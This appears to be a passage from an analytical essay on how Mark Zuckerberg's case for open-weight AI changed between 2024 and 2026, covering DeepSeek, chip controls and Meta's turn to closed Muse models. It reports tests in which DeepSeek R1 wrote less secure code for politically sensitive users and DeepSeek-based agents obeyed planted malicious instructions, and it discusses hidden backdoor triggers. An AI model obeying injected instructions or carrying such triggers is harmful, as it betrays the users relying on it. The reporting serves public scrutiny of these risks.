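Later tests support Zuckerberg's claim about values. In September 2025 CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, reported that three DeepSeek models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models it tested for comparison. The department wants American AI to win, but the result matches what ordinary users had noticed when they asked about Tiananmen Square.

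Some of this is easier to change than he suggested. In February 2025 the AI search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained on about 40,000 prompts to answer questions that DeepSeek's version avoided. This was a small job compared with training R1. It is harder to tell whether such retraining also removes subtler tendencies, such as which facts a model mentions first or which sources it relies on.

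The security company CrowdStrike tested R1's code in November 2025. R1 wrote code with security flaws 19% of the time when the prompts contained nothing political, and 27.2% of the time when CrowdStrike added that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, although the location was irrelevant to the task. A customer in a politically sensitive place might therefore get less secure code without knowing it.

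That is close to what Zuckerberg feared, but CrowdStrike thought DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained R1 to do this on purpose. It suggested that the behavior might be a side effect of training the model to follow the party line. A spy would want a particular flaw that he could find again, not a general drop in quality. CAISI found another weakness that looks more like poor security than sabotage. AI agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were about 12 times as likely as those running on American models to obey malicious instructions that testers had planted in their tasks.

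The evidence supports Zuckerberg's worry about values and makes his worry about code plausible, but it neither shows nor rules out that any Chinese developer has planted a flaw. A deliberate flaw might appear only in response to a secret phrase, and the contests and scanners of 2025 and 2026 showed that experts often miss such triggers even when they have the weights.

CrowdStrike could test R1 without the extra filters on DeepSeek's own service because DeepSeek had published the model's weights. Public scrutiny, the first reason Zuckerberg gave for openness, is therefore the best available protection against the danger he described in 2025, and it works as well for a Chinese open model as for an American one.

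A hospital in Brazil that followed Zuckerberg's advice about models with "some tie to another government" would have to test Llama too. Llama is a foreign model there, and Meta has openly worked with American intelligence agencies since November 2024. There is no evidence that Meta has planted anything in Llama.

### Chips and weights

Patel asked whether China might win by building power stations and data centres faster. Zuckerberg thought the US would be at a significant disadvantage unless it made them easier to build. But he said that American limits on chip exports were "clearly working in a way". Nvidia could sell only weakened chips in China, so DeepSeek's engineers had spent their time getting more performance out of them, which American labs didn't need to do. He thought this was why DeepSeek offered only text when every major new model also handled images and voice.

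The first part is convincing, and he gave DeepSeek's engineering generous credit. The second is doubtful as a general point about the controls, because Alibaba worked under the same ones and had already published models that could interpret images. The shortage of chips also pushed DeepSeek towards methods that needed less computing power, which it then published for anyone to copy.

Chip controls are meant to deny Chinese developers the computing power to train large models, but anyone who downloads a large Llama model gets the result of that computing and needs only enough chips to run it. Zuckerberg could reply that nobody can copy a chip onto a thumb drive, so controls on chips can work where secrecy about weights fails. That is consistent with his view of espionage, but each strong American open-weight release still offsets part of the effect of the controls.

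### Did the offer cause the change?

The military offer may not explain the change in Zuckerberg's reasons, despite the timing. He had already appealed to American advantage in his letter of July 2024, more than three months before the offer, when he warned that the US might lose its lead if development were closed. Two months after the offer, he still gave Rogan most of his original reasons.

DeepSeek explains more of the change than the military offer does. In April 2025 Zuckerberg recalled that a year earlier Llama had been the only really innovative open model. While that was true, any argument for openness was also an argument for Llama. Once DeepSeek released R1, a good open model, the old reasons no longer favoured Llama, because outsiders could examine R1 too, defenders could run it, and it spread power to anyone who downloaded it. It also made little sense to warn that China would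 steal American models when a Chinese company was giving away one nearly as good. To persuade people to choose Llama, Zuckerberg needed reasons that applied to American open models but not to Chinese ones, such as the values in a model and the risk of planted flaws.

Still, he didn't always present Chinese models as a threat. In the Stratechery interview, he cited DeepSeek and other Chinese models as evidence that open source was "taking off in such a huge way", without warning about them. The two April interviews came out within days of each other, so he must have held both views at once and chosen which to express based on the question.

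Trump's return to office probably also influenced Zuckerberg's reasons. When Patel asked about Meta's donation to Trump's inauguration and its $25 million settlement of a lawsuit, Zuckerberg answered that an American company should try to have a productive relationship with whoever is in power, and that Meta couldn't build enough energy supply without that relationship. An argument about beating China suits it better than one about untrustworthy governments having AI that nobody else has. But Trump's return cannot explain the July 2024 letter, which Zuckerberg wrote when Joe Biden was president.

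Llama 4's poor reception came too late to explain what Zuckerberg said to Rogan, but it may help explain why he stopped talking about concentration in April, since a model that trails the leaders does little to keep them in check. Two years after defending Llama as too weak to be dangerous, he had to answer criticism that it was too weak. When Thompson raised the controversy over a version of Llama 4 that Meta had tuned for a ranking site, Zuckerberg said it showed how easily developers could steer the model.

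The military offer may have reinforced the change in Zuckerberg's reasons. A company that wants armies to use its model benefits from warnings about models with foreign ties, and a defence ministry would take the story about waking up to vulnerable systems more seriously than most customers would. But Zuckerberg did not connect the offer to his new reasons in these interviews. More likely, Chinese competition and Meta's need for political allies in Washington led to both.

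### A more selective Meta

Zuckerberg published another letter on 30 July 2025, this time about superintelligence. According to Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*, he cited safety concerns and wrote that Meta would need to be "rigorous" in deciding what to open-source. On an earnings call the same day, he denied that his thinking had particularly changed. He said Meta had always published some models and withheld others, and would continue to do both.

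Zuckerberg had already said that he might withhold models for safety reasons. He told Fridman in 2023 that he was undecided about systems close to superintelligence, and told Patel in April 2024 that he would hold back a model if a qualitative change in its abilities made release irresponsible. People who now accused him of abandoning a promise to publish everything were wrong, because he hadn't made that promise.

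His other explanation on the call was harder to reconcile with what he had said before. He said some models were getting too big for most people to use, so he wondered whether sharing them was "really just primarily helping competitors". Engadget compared this with his 2024 letter, in which he had played down the risk of giving away a technical advantage. As recently as April, he had told Patel that the value of Behemoth, Meta's largest model, was that people could distil it into something smaller, but by July he was treating the size of such a model as a reason to doubt that Meta should publish it.

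The safety explanation also has a problem. As a company gets closer to superintelligence, letting everyone download its model might become more dangerous, but it also becomes more dangerous for that company to be the only one with such a model. Zuckerberg had been worrying about that kind of sole control since 2023. On the call he spoke only of "a whole different set of safety concerns" and didn't say how he would weigh them against the danger of one company having sole control.

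At the same time, Meta hired new researchers, formed Meta Superintelligence Labs and prioritised models it could keep private and charge for, as Bloomberg recounted in The Star's *Five takeaways from Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI*. Meta released the new lab's first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without publishing its weights. Meta now had the same commercial reason as OpenAI to keep its weights private.

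Meta's turn to closed models with Muse Spark also tested Zuckerberg's suggestion to Patel that other companies might be publishing models only because Meta did. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai kept publishing strong models after that turn, and OpenAI released gpt-oss within days of the July 2025 letter. The test is imperfect because Meta never said it was giving up on open models, and its competitors may have expected it to return to them. So far, competition among the Chinese developers seems to have been enough to keep new releases coming.

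Meta resumed publishing weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, and planned to publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark later. It now kept its strongest models closed at first and published smaller or older ones. This gives defenders who pay for the closed model a head start, but it also leaves Meta with stronger models than everyone who relies on its downloads.

### Checks and balances again

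Zuckerberg published his 6,500-word essay on the day Muse Glimmer came out. The Star counted at least 16 references to open source in it. He again discussed the concentration of power, which he had not raised in either April 2025 interview, and rejected the idea that AI is so dangerous that only "an extreme concentration of power" can make it safe. He wrote that history gives little reason to hope that an absolute power will look after everyone else, and that there is "no such thing as a singular benevolent superintelligence".

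The historical point is strong, but Zuckerberg was attacking a more extreme position than his main rivals had taken. Anthropic and OpenAI wanted tighter controls on the most capable systems, but both sold access to most of what they built. Someone can support such controls and still want several companies, outside auditors and an elected government to share power over AI. Concerns about concentrated power may also apply to Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes.

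Zuckerberg kept the newer reasons in the essay alongside the old one. He wanted America and its allies to lead, and complained that building infrastructure was harder in the US than in China. He had become more confident in chip controls, which he now called "successful for slowing the progress of foreign labs". The best Chinese models were then only months behind the best American ones, so the controls had not stopped China from competing. They may have kept the gap from closing, but nobody can know what China would have built with all the chips it wanted.

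The Star described the essay as more philosophical than technical, and as part of a wider campaign against OpenAI and Anthropic by technology executives who wanted broader access to AI. It also found his prediction that AI would create jobs ironic, because Meta had cut 8,000 jobs that year as it turned towards AI.

A month later he spoke to Alex Heath on the Sources podcast, a few days before Meta launched a personal AI agent, also called Muse. He said he was "much more worried" about a few labs or people controlling something so capable. He criticised labs for training more advanced models and "not even releasing them", according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is 'quite dangerous'*. He didn't name any company, but Heath mentioned Anthropic and OpenAI in his next question.

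Zuckerberg also argued, much as he had to Patel and Rogan, that if one AI can hack into systems, everyone should have an AI to harden their own. Somebody still has to install the repairs. An agent that works around the clock might help by installing updates for its owner, but it would need a lot of access to the owner's devices, and attackers would then try to take it over.

By this time he had largely stopped linking safety to open weights. "It's not that everything we do is open source either," he told Heath. The Next Web pointed out that the wide distribution he now favoured would come through a Meta product rather than models people could download. That kind of access may be more useful to most people. Zuckerberg said users would start with about 100 million free tokens a week and a virtual machine for the agent to work on. Meta hopes to earn money from subscriptions and a small cut of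 the agent's transactions.

But a closed agent does much less to limit Meta's power. Zuckerberg hoped to promise that "even Meta cannot see the content" on a user's virtual machine, and had recruited Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of the encrypted messaging service Signal, to make that possible. Meta had not yet published the design, so outsiders could not check the claim. If the system works, it will protect people's privacy, though it may make abuse harder for Meta to spot. Meta would still decide what the agent may do, what it costs and who may use it. Someone who loses access to Muse can keep working only if Meta or another company has published the weights of a comparable model.
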